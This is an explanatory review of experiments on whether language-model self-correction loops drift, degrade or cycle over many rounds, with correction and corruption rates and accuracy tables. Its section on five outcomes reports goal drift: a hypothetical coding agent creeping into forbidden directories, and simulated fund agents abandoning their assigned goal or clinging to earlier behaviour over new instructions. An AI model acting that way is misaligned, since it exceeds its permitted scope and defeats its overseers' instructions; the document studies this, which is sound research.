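# Do AI Self-Correction Loops Stay Stable? Testing for Drift over Many Cycles

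## What a self-correction loop is and what would count as drift

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time, and it can take its own earlier writing as input. In a self-correction loop, the model reviews and revises its own output, then does the same with the revised version, and so on. Each pass is one cycle. People use these loops to polish prose, repair programs, keep notes during long tasks, and even rewrite the model's standing instructions. A few cycles often help, but only experiments can show whether the result stays sound over dozens or hundreds of cycles.

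*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an email whose first draft reads "Send me the data ASAP". In the first cycle, the critique is that this sounds rude, and the revision becomes "Hi Ashley, could you please send me the data at your earliest convenience?" The next two cycles are hypothetical. In the second, the critique is that Ashley may not know what the data is for, so the revision asks for "the data for the report". In the third, the critique is that the request could be warmer, so the revision opens with "There is no rush". Every revision addresses its critique, but an urgent request has become one that tells Ashley to take her time and refers to a report nobody had mentioned.

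### The parts of a loop

An experiment on a self-correction loop has to specify several things, all of which appear in the email example. One is the state, which is whatever passes from one cycle to the next. In the email, the state is the text of the message. In other loops it can be a program, a document, a file of notes, or a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins). A run's trajectory is the sequence of states it produces.

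A loop also depends on the model and its instruction. One cycle may take several model calls, since critique and revision are often separate steps, and the wording of the instruction can greatly affect the results. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) ran 12-turn loops on ideas, code and hard mathematics problems. On the mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B finished with about 82 percent of answers right when instructed to elaborate on each step, and about 34 percent when instructed simply to improve the solution.

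The experimenter must also decide how much history to keep. In a memoryless loop, the model receives only the current state. Javaji and colleagues used an extreme version in which, after the first turn, the model received its previous response and the instruction to improve it, but not the original task. In a history-carrying loop, earlier attempts or critiques stay in the model's context, the text it receives as input. Self-Refine works this way, appending every earlier draft and critique to the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. In a history-carrying version of the email loop, "ASAP" would still be in the context at the third cycle.

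Feedback can come from the model itself or from outside, such as from a test that runs the program. Self-Refine, an early paper, reported larger gains on mathematics problems with outside feedback. When ChatGPT assessed its own solutions, its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases, and accuracy rose from 74.8 to 75.0 percent. When an external source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gains rose to 5 percent or more.

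Finally, the loop needs a stopping rule, which may be a limit on cycles, an outside test, or the model's own judgement that it has finished. These loops have become ordinary, and one plugin, Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, has 196,527 listed installs. It intercepts the model's attempt to end a session and feeds the same prompt back in until the task is complete, while the files and the record of past changes carry over.

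### Notation

Write x(t) for the state after t cycles. If the model always picks its likeliest output, a memoryless loop is just a function applied repeatedly:

x(t+1) = f(x(t))

Here f bundles together the model, its instruction and its settings. If the model samples from among several plausible outputs, the current state fixes only a probability distribution over next states:

x(t+1) ~ P( · | x(t))

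*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes this second form for repeated rephrasing and translation. Temperature controls the sampling. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and higher values give less likely tokens a better chance.

If the loop is deterministic, a single repeated state determines everything that follows. If x(7) equals x(3), then x(8) must equal x(4), and the loop repeats the same cycle forever. The shortest such cycle is a fixed point, a state that f returns unchanged. With sampling, we can infer much less from a repeat, because the next draw may produce a new state. Setting the temperature to 0 does not quite guarantee determinism. As Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out, commercial model services still give varying results at that setting. In *If It's Not Buggy,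 Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) ran a bug-fixing loop through Google's service. They checked that the outputs stayed deterministic during their runs but could not guarantee that a rerun would match.

The same notation covers loops that carry their history, as long as x(t) includes that history. The state then grows with every cycle, so it cannot repeat exactly, even when the newest draft is identical to an earlier one. A loop that retrains a model's weights on its own output is a different process, because it changes f itself. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of retraining from refinement at the time of use.

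### Why a handful of rounds is not enough

Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from 2023, set the pattern for much of the later work and used short runs. In Self-Refine, one model drafted an answer, then criticised and revised it for at most four rounds. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. Most of the gain came early. On a task that required a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three.

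Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, applied a similar idea to agents, which are models that act over many steps through tools or in a simulated environment. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which is included in its context for the next attempt. The memory usually holds only the last one to three reflections, so older ones are dropped. With this method, an agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks over 12 trials.

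These experiments tested whether revision helps, which a few rounds can show, but a few rounds reveal little about stability. If each cycle loses 1 percent of a document's content, 96 percent remains after four cycles, and ordinary variation between runs could easily hide the loss. After a hundred cycles, 37 percent remains. If one cycle in fifty does serious damage, about 8 percent of four-cycle runs would contain such a failure, compared with 87 percent of hundred-cycle runs. Four cycles are also too few to reveal a loop that returns to the same state every ten.

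Early scores can be a poor guide to later ones. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models repeatedly edit documents and undo the edits, and scored how well the original survived. After two interactions, GPT 5 scored 91.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1. After twenty, GPT 5 scored 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1. The researchers attribute the losses to sparse but severe errors that compound. The models followed new editing instructions instead of reviewing their own work, so the test is close to a self-correction loop but not a pure case. But each edit started from the model's previous output, so errors can compound in the same way.

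### Five outcomes

Drift is a cumulative movement of content, behaviour or aims away from the starting point or the task, beyond what random variation would produce, as happened with the email. A loop can also keep changing without moving in any consistent direction, or move away from its starting point by improving, so it helps to separate five outcomes.

- *Improvement, then plateau.* Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers for ten rounds; most of the editing happened in the first few, and a separate model preferred the final version in all ten cases it judged.
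- *Degradation*, which is drift that lowers quality by a standard fixed in advance. In the coding loops of Javaji and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.0 began with 90 percent of programs correct under an instruction to make them faster, and pass rates of the stronger models often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn.
- *Churn*, or continual change of wording with no detectable change in quality or behaviour. When GPT-4o wrote the fiftieth version of its own system prompt for Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" became "Dynamic", the eight-section outline stayed put, and the model's accompanying note announced a "remarkable evolution".
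- *A cyclic attractor*, a small set of states that the loop enters and then repeats in order. Qwen2.5-7B, rephrasing one sentence for Geng and colleagues, went back and forth between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".
- *Drift of aims*, where the work comes to serve something other than the assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, give the hypothetical example of a coding agent that may change only certain files and gradually expands into forbidden directories.

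In the degradation example, the model no longer had the original problem after the first turn, so part of the collapse may come from losing the specification rather than from repeated revision. To tell the two apart, an experiment would need a second condition with the problem restated each turn.

Drift of aims is the hardest of the five to observe, because an agent can keep producing competent work for the wrong purpose. Arike and colleagues measured it in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt sets a goal, such as maximising profit, while news and messages push towards a competing one, such as cutting emissions. The agent's purchases show which goal it follows. All four models they tested showed some drift, including the best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

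Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They scored drift from 0 (all the money in stocks that fit the goal) to 1 (all of it in other stocks). Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at essentially zero. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently held to the original goal.

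In another experiment, each model pursued one goal, then received a system prompt with the opposite goal while its earlier messages stayed in context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch goals, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. This matters for history-carrying loops, where a model's past output always stays in context. Keeping the history preserves the original request, but it also preserves earlier deviations, and some models follow their earlier behavior instead of the instruction. The evidence is indirect, however, because the fund simulation applied outside pressure and none of these agents was revising its own work.

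### Settling down and staying good

Testing a self-correction loop requires separate measurements of whether the text has stopped changing and whether it has improved. Wu and colleagues measured change by edit distance, roughly the share of characters that differ between one version and the next. At temperature 0, it fell from 5.9 percent in the first round to 0.03 percent in the last, so the abstracts had settled. To check whether they had also improved, Wu and colleagues asked another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to compare versions. Its verdict was favourable, with top marks for clarity, style and technical accuracy, but it covered only ten abstracts, and a judge that merely preferred the usual style of language models might have given similar scores.

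The loops of Javaji and colleagues show more clearly that small changes between turns can accompany either better or worse results. They represented each response as a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, and measured how far this moved from one turn to the next. In coding, the movement shrank sharply after the second turn while the programs stopped working. In mathematics it was smaller still, yet Llama-3.1-8B went from 6.9 to 40.5 percent correct over the 12 turns and Claude Sonnet 4.0 from 32.4 to 45.2 percent. Whether a loop improves its outputs depends on how often a cycle corrects a wrong output and how often it spoils a right one, and the amount of editing measures neither. Small changes can also add up if they all go in the same direction, so Javaji and colleagues separately measured each response's distance from the first.

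A loop can stop changing by accident. Wang-Lin and colleagues had models repair programs by specifying a passage to replace and supplying the new text. If the passage did not exist in the program, the edit failed and the program did not change. At temperature 0 that counts as a fixed point, even though the model had just reported a bug.

A loop can also cycle between answers. In one of their runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the expression "l - k + 1" to "l - k", then changed it back, with a confident explanation each time. Some of the two-step cycles they found alternate between a program that passes every test and one that fails, so stopping such a loop at turn 20 would give the opposite result from stopping it at turn 21.

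## Checking an answer again and again: corrected errors against new errors

Self-correction is easiest to score when every answer is either right or wrong. A model solves a set of problems, reviews each answer, and keeps it or replaces it. Accuracy before and after the review shows the net effect, but not how many answers changed. Accuracy stays the same whether a cycle fixes ten answers and spoils ten or changes nothing. The difference matters over many cycles, because a loop that keeps changing answers can turn more right ones into wrong ones.

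### Four counts and two rates

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, separates the gains from the losses with a paired audit. The experimenter scores the same problems before and after one cycle, using the same rule both times, and counts four groups:

- wrong answers that stay wrong
- wrong answers that become right (corrections)
- right answers that become wrong (corruptions)
- right answers that stay right

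The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that the cycle makes right. The corruption rate, γ, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If p0 is the accuracy before the cycle and p1 the accuracy after it, then

p1 − p0 = (1 − p0)c − p0γ

The first term is the share of all problems whose answers change from wrong to right, and the second is the share whose answers change from right to wrong. The equation follows from counting these changes, so it holds for any set of paired results.

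In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again with a worked solution by another model, Mistral, in its prompt. Corrected and new errors can be counted here as they are in self-correction, although the added solution came from another model. Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (c = 0.40) but replaced 114 of its 419 right answers with wrong ones (γ = 0.27), so its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent. When Reitich swapped the roles, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and replaced only 10 of its 173 right answers with wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 percent. Reitich concludes that c and γ describe a whole procedure, including the prompt and the set of problems, and are not fixed properties of a model.

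Rearranging the identity gives a break-even condition. A cycle raises accuracy only if

c/γ > p0/(1 − p0)

The right-hand side is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 75 percent accuracy it is 3, so the correction rate must be more than three times the corruption rate. At 95 percent it is 19, and at 99 percent it is 99. Since the correction rate c cannot exceed 1, a model that starts at 95 percent and corrupts more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it corrects every error. More accurate models therefore have less to gain from a review and need a much lower corruption rate to benefit from it.

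Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates for a single round of revision. The study tested 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic word problems), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The table shows four of these cases. Its break-even column was calculated from Zhang's counts.

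| Model and benchmark | Right before | c | γ | c needed to break even | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 4.0% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 16.3% | +6.5 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 8.6% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 45.6% | −1.1 points |

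The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, yet its accuracy rose 25.5 points while the larger one's fell 1.1. The smaller model started with only 230 of its 1,319 answers right, so it had far more errors to correct than right answers to lose.

However, 17.4 percent is a low starting accuracy for grade-school arithmetic, and some of the "corrected" answers may have been right from the start but in a form that the scoring program could not read. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes in accuracy due to the content of the answers from those due to their format. It attributes most of the apparent effect of self-correction, both gains and losses, to format, and estimates that the effect of content is near zero for capable models. Measured values of c and γ can therefore depend heavily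 on how answers are scored. In Zhang's checks, Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.1 percent on GSM8K after revision under a rule that kept the old answer unless the model explicitly changed it, and 0.0 percent when Zhang scored the newly written answer directly.

### Many cycles at constant rates

Suppose that c and γ stay the same from one cycle to the next, and let p(t) be the accuracy after t cycles. A share 1 − γ of the right answers stay right, and a share c of the wrong ones become right, so

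p(t+1) = (1 − γ)p(t) + c(1 − p(t))

This is a two-state model, because the only thing it tracks about an answer is whether it is right. Accuracy stops moving when corrections and corruptions balance, that is, when c(1 − p*) = γp*. Solving for p* gives the long-run accuracy:

p* = c/(c + γ)

Subtracting p* from both sides of the equation for p(t+1) gives

p(t+1) − p* = (1 − c − γ)(p(t) − p*)

Each cycle therefore multiplies the distance from p* by 1 − c − γ. The starting accuracy p0 affects how far accuracy moves, but not the long-run accuracy p*. The loop raises accuracy when p0 is below p* and lowers it when p0 is above p*. This is equivalent to the break-even condition, because c/γ exceeds p0/(1 − p0) exactly when p0 is below p*.

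If each cycle corrects 20 percent of wrong answers (c = 0.20) and makes 5 percent of right answers wrong (γ = 0.05), long-run accuracy is 0.20/0.25, or 80 percent. Each cycle reduces the gap between current and long-run accuracy to 75 percent of its previous size.

| Cycles | Starting at 90% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| 2 | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| 5 | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| 10 | 80.6% | 78.9% |
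| 20 | 80.0% | 79.9% |

After twenty cycles both runs look stable, but individual answers are still changing. In each further cycle, 5 percent of the right answers become wrong and 20 percent of the wrong answers become right. Each of these changes affects 4 percent of all answers, so they cancel out. A right answer has only a 36 percent chance of staying right through twenty consecutive cycles.

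With repeated checking, accuracy climbs towards 100 percent if some errors are corrected and no new ones are introduced (c > 0, γ = 0), and falls towards zero if new errors are introduced and none are corrected (c = 0, γ > 0).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equations under different names and tested them on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen-Max and Llama3-8B. They estimated both rates from a single round, and the accuracy curves they predicted from those rates closely matched the results of five actual rounds on eight benchmarks. They also varied Llama3-8B's starting accuracy from 0 to 100 percent by giving it different mixes of right and wrong answers. Accuracy converged to the same value each time, as the equations predict.

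These experiments suit the model well because the loop was memoryless and each round asked the question again without requesting a critique. Yang and colleagues checked that the rates stayed nearly constant over the rounds, but they show this only for Llama3-8B. They also ran only five rounds, which leaves the long run partly untested. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy changed more slowly than Llama3-8B's and was further from its predicted limit when the experiment ended, so its long-run accuracy is an extrapolation.

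### GPT-4 in 2023

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known negative result on self-correction. GPT-4 answered 95.5 percent of a sample of GSM8K problems correctly at first, 91.5 percent after reviewing its answers once, and 89.0 percent after reviewing them twice. On CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its accuracy fell from 82.0 to 79.5 percent after the first review, then rose to 80.0 percent after the second. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents, its accuracy stayed at 49.0 percent after the first review and fell to 43.0 percent after the second.

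Reitich used the GSM8K totals to calculate limits on how many answers GPT-4 corrected and corrupted. In a sample of 200 problems, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 in the first round, so corruptions exceeded corrections by eight. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 made between zero and nine corrections and between eight and seventeen corruptions. The corruption rate, γ, was therefore between 4.2 and 8.9 percent, while the correction rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

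Huang and colleagues also ran a version that used the known solution to decide when to stop, so that GPT-4 never revised an answer that was already right. Accuracy rose to 97.5 percent, or 195 of 200. Because this procedure cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one, Reitich could infer that GPT-4 corrected four of its nine errors. GPT-4 could therefore fix some of its mistakes, but without the known solution it could not reliably tell which answers to leave alone.

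The number of correct answers fell by eight in the first round and by five in the second. If we assume that the rates stayed constant, the distance from p* shrank by a factor of 5/8, which implies c of about 0.32, γ of about 0.06 and a long-run accuracy of about 85 percent. But this estimate is fragile. If GPT-4 had got one more answer right in the second round, the long-run figure would be 87.5 percent, and with one fewer it would be 79.5 percent. The two rounds also give only two equations for two unknowns, so they can't be used to test whether the rates stayed constant.

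HotpotQA offers a rough test of whether the rates are constant. Under the two-state model, if accuracy does not change in the first round, it is already at p* and should not change in the second round either. On HotpotQA, it stayed the same in the first round but fell by six points in the second. Chance could account for some of the drop, but the result does not support constant rates.

### Newer models and the verify-first prompt

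Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, applied the two-state model to more recent systems on GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of inference). They report testing seven models, although the results in their abstract add up to eight. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed level for o4-mini, and fell for GPT-5 and the remaining models. The corruption rate separated the groups, and was below 0.5 percent for the models that held steady or improved.

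A model needs a near-zero corruption rate when most of its answers are already right, so that boundary should not be read as a general law. By the break-even condition, a γ of 0.5 percent requires a c of 9.5 percent at a starting accuracy of 95 percent, but only 1.5 percent at 75 percent. In Zhang's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points while spoiling 19.1 percent of its right answers.

Rates this small are also hard to measure. If c is 5 percent, a γ of 1 percent gives a long-run accuracy of 83 percent, and a γ of 0.5 percent gives 91 percent. In a test with 200 right answers, we would expect about two corruptions at the higher γ and one at the lower.

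Liu and Meng then tested a verify-first prompt, which has the model check its answer before revising it. With GPT-4o-mini, the prompt cut the corruption rate from 2 percent to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A corruption rate of 2 percent can account for a loss of at most 2 points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The prompt made almost no difference to models whose corruption rate was already below the boundary. Because only the prompt changed, this is better evidence that corruption causes the decline than a comparison between different models.

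The gain of 0.2 points also shows that preventing corruption keeps a loop from getting worse but does not make it correct errors. In an extreme case, one of Zhang's runs, OLMo-3-7B was told to keep its previous answer unless it found a concrete contradiction, and the scoring rule kept the old answer whenever the model's decision was unclear. The same 533 of 1,319 GSM8K answers were right before and after the review, so the procedure was perfectly stable even though about 60 percent of the answers were wrong.

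In another experiment, Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for reviewing the same BoolQ answers. Average accuracy fell with all five. It fell least with a neutral instruction to double-check, while forcefully encouraging the models to switch answers added more new errors than corrections.

Better checking methods can raise c while leaving γ nearly unchanged. *BiVerify* (2026) compares three methods on 1,190 mathematics answers, of which 543 were right at first and 647 wrong. ProgCo, an earlier method that checks answers with programs, corrected 61 of the wrong answers and spoiled 20 of the right ones. BiVerify, which checks solutions both forwards and backwards, corrected 261 and spoiled 22. If those rates held over repeated use, long-run accuracy would be about 72 percent with ProgCo and 91 percent with BiVerify.

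Another option is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained a classifier, or gate, to decide from the first response whether a revision was worthwhile. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8 percent on BoolQ without revision, 72.3 percent when it revised every answer, and 86.0 percent with the gate. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, but the gate left it at 56.1 because it blocked the helpful revisions too. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records do not always confirm that the gate's test questions were separate from its training questions.

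### Free answers and multiple choice

Question format affects how often a model changes its answer. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, from SmolLM2-1.7B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. One set of questions was about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other was about common misconceptions. The models reviewed their answers for up to five rounds, with all their earlier answers in context.

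With free answers, accuracy rose quickly in the first one or two rounds, then levelled off or fell. The early changes were mostly corrections, and corruptions became more common later. With multiple choice, the models changed few answers, so they kept their right answers but also most of their wrong ones, and accuracy rose slowly, if at all. Both rates, c and γ, were low with multiple choice and higher with free answers.

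Rahmani and colleagues attribute the late losses with free answers to semantic drift, meaning that the answers move away from the question. The counts do not establish that cause. Even if the rates of corruption and correction stay constant, rising accuracy leaves more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix, so corruptions become more numerous and corrections rarer. Also, a simple text match marked the multiple-choice answers, whereas another language model judged the free ones, so some of the apparent changes between right and wrong may come from inconsistent judging.

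The rise followed by a fall is more informative, because the two-state model can't produce it when c + γ is below 1. Accuracy then moves steadily towards p* without reversing. Either the rates changed from round to round, or earlier answers in context influenced later ones, or the average combines models or kinds of questions with different rates. For example, if some models improve quickly and others decline slowly, their average accuracy can rise and then fall even though each model's rates are constant.

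### When the rates do not stay constant

A two-state model with a single correction rate c treats all wrong answers as equally easy to fix. Suppose an AI model never spoils a right answer and starts with 100 wrong ones, of which 50 have a 40 percent chance of correction in each cycle and 50 have no chance. The first cycle corrects 20 of 100, so c appears to be 20 percent. The second corrects 12 of the remaining 80, or 15 percent, and the third about 7 of 68, or 11 percent. The rate falls because fewer of the remaining errors are easy to fix, even though the AI model hasn't changed. A forecast based on the first cycle would be 11 wrong answers after ten cycles, but about 50 would remain.

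Corruption can work the same way. If some right answers are more fragile than others, the model will spoil those first, and γ will fall as the loop continues. But the model probably wavers on problems whose answers it has just corrected, so those answers may be easier to spoil than ones that were right from the start. That would push γ up again, and neither change would be visible in a single round.

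Several results suggest that problems do differ in this way. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested three models on a harder version of GSM8K. GPT-3.5 answered 66 percent of the problems correctly and corrected 26.8 percent of its errors, while DeepSeek answered 94 percent correctly and corrected 16.7 percent of its errors. The paper proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. The comparison is weak because DeepSeek made only about 30 errors in 500 problems and corrected about five of them. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on program repair and found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task.

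Experiments with perfect feedback support the same conclusion. In the two-state model, a loop that never revises a right answer should eventually reach 100 percent accuracy. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) gave Llama models this kind of feedback, telling them when an answer was wrong but not where the mistake was. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9 percent to 20 or 25 percent, depending on the revision method. It may have stayed below 100 percent because the model had too few attempts, or because the model had almost no chance of solving some of the problems.

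Reitich tested how well one pair of rates works for dissimilar problems. Mistral again solved each problem with a worked solution by Llama 3.2 in its prompt, this time on arithmetic expressions at five levels of nesting. Reitich estimated the rates from two samples and predicted accuracy on a third. When the third sample had the same mix of levels, one pair of rates pooled across all levels was enough, with an average error of 0.8 percentage points. Reitich then reweighted the third sample so that all its problems came from a single level. The pooled rates' average error rose to 7.1 points, compared with 3.8 points for rates estimated separately at each level.

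The error on the original mix was small partly because the forecast was too high at some levels and too low at others, and these errors cancelled out. In a loop, each cycle changes the mix of problems that are still wrong, so the errors may not keep cancelling. This is hard to fix on ordinary benchmarks because they do not label their problems by type. On GSM8K, Reitich found that question length barely helped to predict the rates. Dividing the problems too finely also makes the estimated rates for each group noisier, because they are based on fewer answers.

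A forecast over many cycles also assumes that the next cycle's effect on an answer depends only on whether the answer is currently right. Reitich tested this on two successive steps. Mistral solved each problem alone, then again with Llama 3.2's worked solution. Qwen 2.5 then checked the result and replaced it if it seemed wrong. Reitich measured the rates for each step, combined them to predict the effect of both, and compared the prediction with the actual result.

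When all the measurements came from the same 600 problems, the average gap between the predicted and actual probabilities of ending up right ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 across three samples, though in one group of problems a single probability was off by 0.13. When Reitich took the rates from two samples and tested them on a third, the average gap grew to between 0.10 and 0.17. Much of that came from groups with few answers, and weighting by the number of answers reduced it to between 0.02 and 0.03.

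Pooling caused larger errors for some kinds of problem. In one test sample, pooled rates overestimated final accuracy by 12 points on pairs of linear equations and by 11 points on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type cut those errors to 2 and 6 points. The experiment had only two steps, performed by different models under different instructions, so it doesn't show how well such a forecast would hold over dozens of cycles with one model. An experimenter can test this by recording which answers are right after every cycle and checking whether newly corrected answers are more likely to go wrong again than answers that have been right throughout.

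## Revising with earlier attempts in view, with and without outside feedback

An earlier draft in the context can help a model's next attempt by providing sound steps to reuse or ruling out an approach that failed. But language models also tend to continue patterns in their input, so the model may repeat the draft's errors. To see which effect is stronger, an experimenter can compare revisions with answers the same model writes from scratch.

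### The pull of a wrong draft

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 11 models. For each of eight tasks, they took wrong drafts from the three open-weight models that did best on it. They kept only problems on which those models had given at least two right and two wrong answers. Each of the 11 models then attempted the problems under three conditions: with no draft in its prompt, with one wrong draft, and with two. The prompts with drafts instructed the model to check each draft step by step, give a verdict on it, and then write a solution. The table shows accuracy on 21 problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition.

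| Model | From scratch | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1% | 54.2% | 52.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 34.2% | 32.7% |
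| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 19.6% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 10.4% | 7.4% | 10.4% |

Most open-weight models lost between 8 and 15 points with one wrong draft, and GPT-OSS-20B lost 38. GPT-5 lost about 6, while the Gemini models, which solved nearly every problem, lost almost nothing. The smaller differences are uncertain because there were only 21 problems, but the losses were also large on larger problem sets. On 653 puzzles from the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, Qwen3-32B fell from 78.5 percent to 43.4 percent with one wrong draft and 25.5 percent with two.

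Every draft was wrong, so the middle column is a correction rate. GPT-OSS-20B corrected 20.5 percent of the drafts, which would count as progress in an experiment that only compared answers before and after revision. But it solved 58.6 percent of the same problems without a draft. A loop can therefore correct some wrong answers and still do worse than starting again.

Part of the loss came from the instruction to check the draft. When Cheng and colleagues removed that instruction but left the draft in place, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the HMMT problems rose from 20.5 to 42.3 percent, recovering more than half of its 38-point loss. The effect varied by model and task. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, removing the instruction instead lowered Nemotron-32B's accuracy from 49.4 to 39.4 percent.

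Cheng and colleagues also used the Game of 24 to measure how closely a new answer resembles the draft. Each solution is a small tree of arithmetic operations, so they counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written with a wrong draft in view were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch. This remained true when the prompt no longer included an invitation to reuse sound ideas.

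Labelling the draft as incorrect helped some models much more than others. On the HMMT problems, the label raised Nemotron-32B's score from 65.5 to 77.1 percent, close to the 80.4 percent it scored from scratch. GPT-OSS-20B rose only from 20.5 to 27.1 percent, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 48.5 to 40.0 percent. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, five of six models did better with a labelled wrong draft than from scratch, perhaps because the label ruled out one of the options.

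Cheng and colleagues also separately examined the attempts in which the model itself had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In those, Nemotron-7B scored 83.1 percent on problems from AIME 2025, compared with 67.8 percent when it started from scratch. GPT-OSS-20B scored 33.9 percent on the HMMT problems, compared with 57.2 percent from scratch. This selection favours the model because it excludes every attempt in which the check failed, so GPT-OSS-20B's low score shows that a model can recognise that a draft is wrong and still do worse than if it had started from scratch.

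### From one revision to a loop

Cheng and colleagues then ran GPT-OSS-20B in a loop. The model first answered each problem without a draft, and each output, right or wrong, became the draft for the next cycle. Averaged over 16 trajectories, accuracy gradually declined. When they instead had the model write independent answers and took the most common one as final, accuracy steadily improved.

The experiment used GPT-OSS-20B because it was among the models that wrong drafts hurt most, so its decline may not be typical. The loop carried forward only the latest output, so one earlier attempt was enough to cause the decline. The experiment did not test the effect of a long history.

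For accuracy to decline, GPT-OSS-20B must have spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones, so contextual drag from wrong drafts cannot be the only cause. This is compatible with the paper's finding that right drafts usually raise accuracy compared with starting from scratch. If a model solves half of a set of problems from scratch and 80 percent of them with a right draft, the draft has helped, but a loop would still lose a fifth of its right answers in each cycle.

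Two remedies recovered some of the loss. In one, the model first filtered the draft, keeping only steps that seemed correct and useful. With the checking instruction removed, filtering raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on GPQA from 26.7 to 43.7 percent, still below the 47.0 percent it reached from scratch, and at least doubled the computation. The other remedy trained the model to start over whenever it found an error. On AIME 2024, accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5 to 40.6 percent, but the gains on three other competitions were between 2 and 7 points, and the trained model made less use of correct drafts.

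### Independent sampling as a control

A revision loop uses more computation than a single answer, and extra computation often raises accuracy however it is used. Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism takes seven model calls: one draft, three critiques and three revisions. A fair control makes seven independent attempts at the same problem and takes the most common answer. It uses the same model and roughly the same amount of computation, but no output enters a later prompt, so errors cannot accumulate.

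However, voting has an advantage over a loop because it combines several answers, while a loop usually returns its last one. The accuracy of a single fresh answer is therefore a useful second control. GPT-OSS-20B's loop became less accurate than its first answers, so voting's advantage does not explain the decline.

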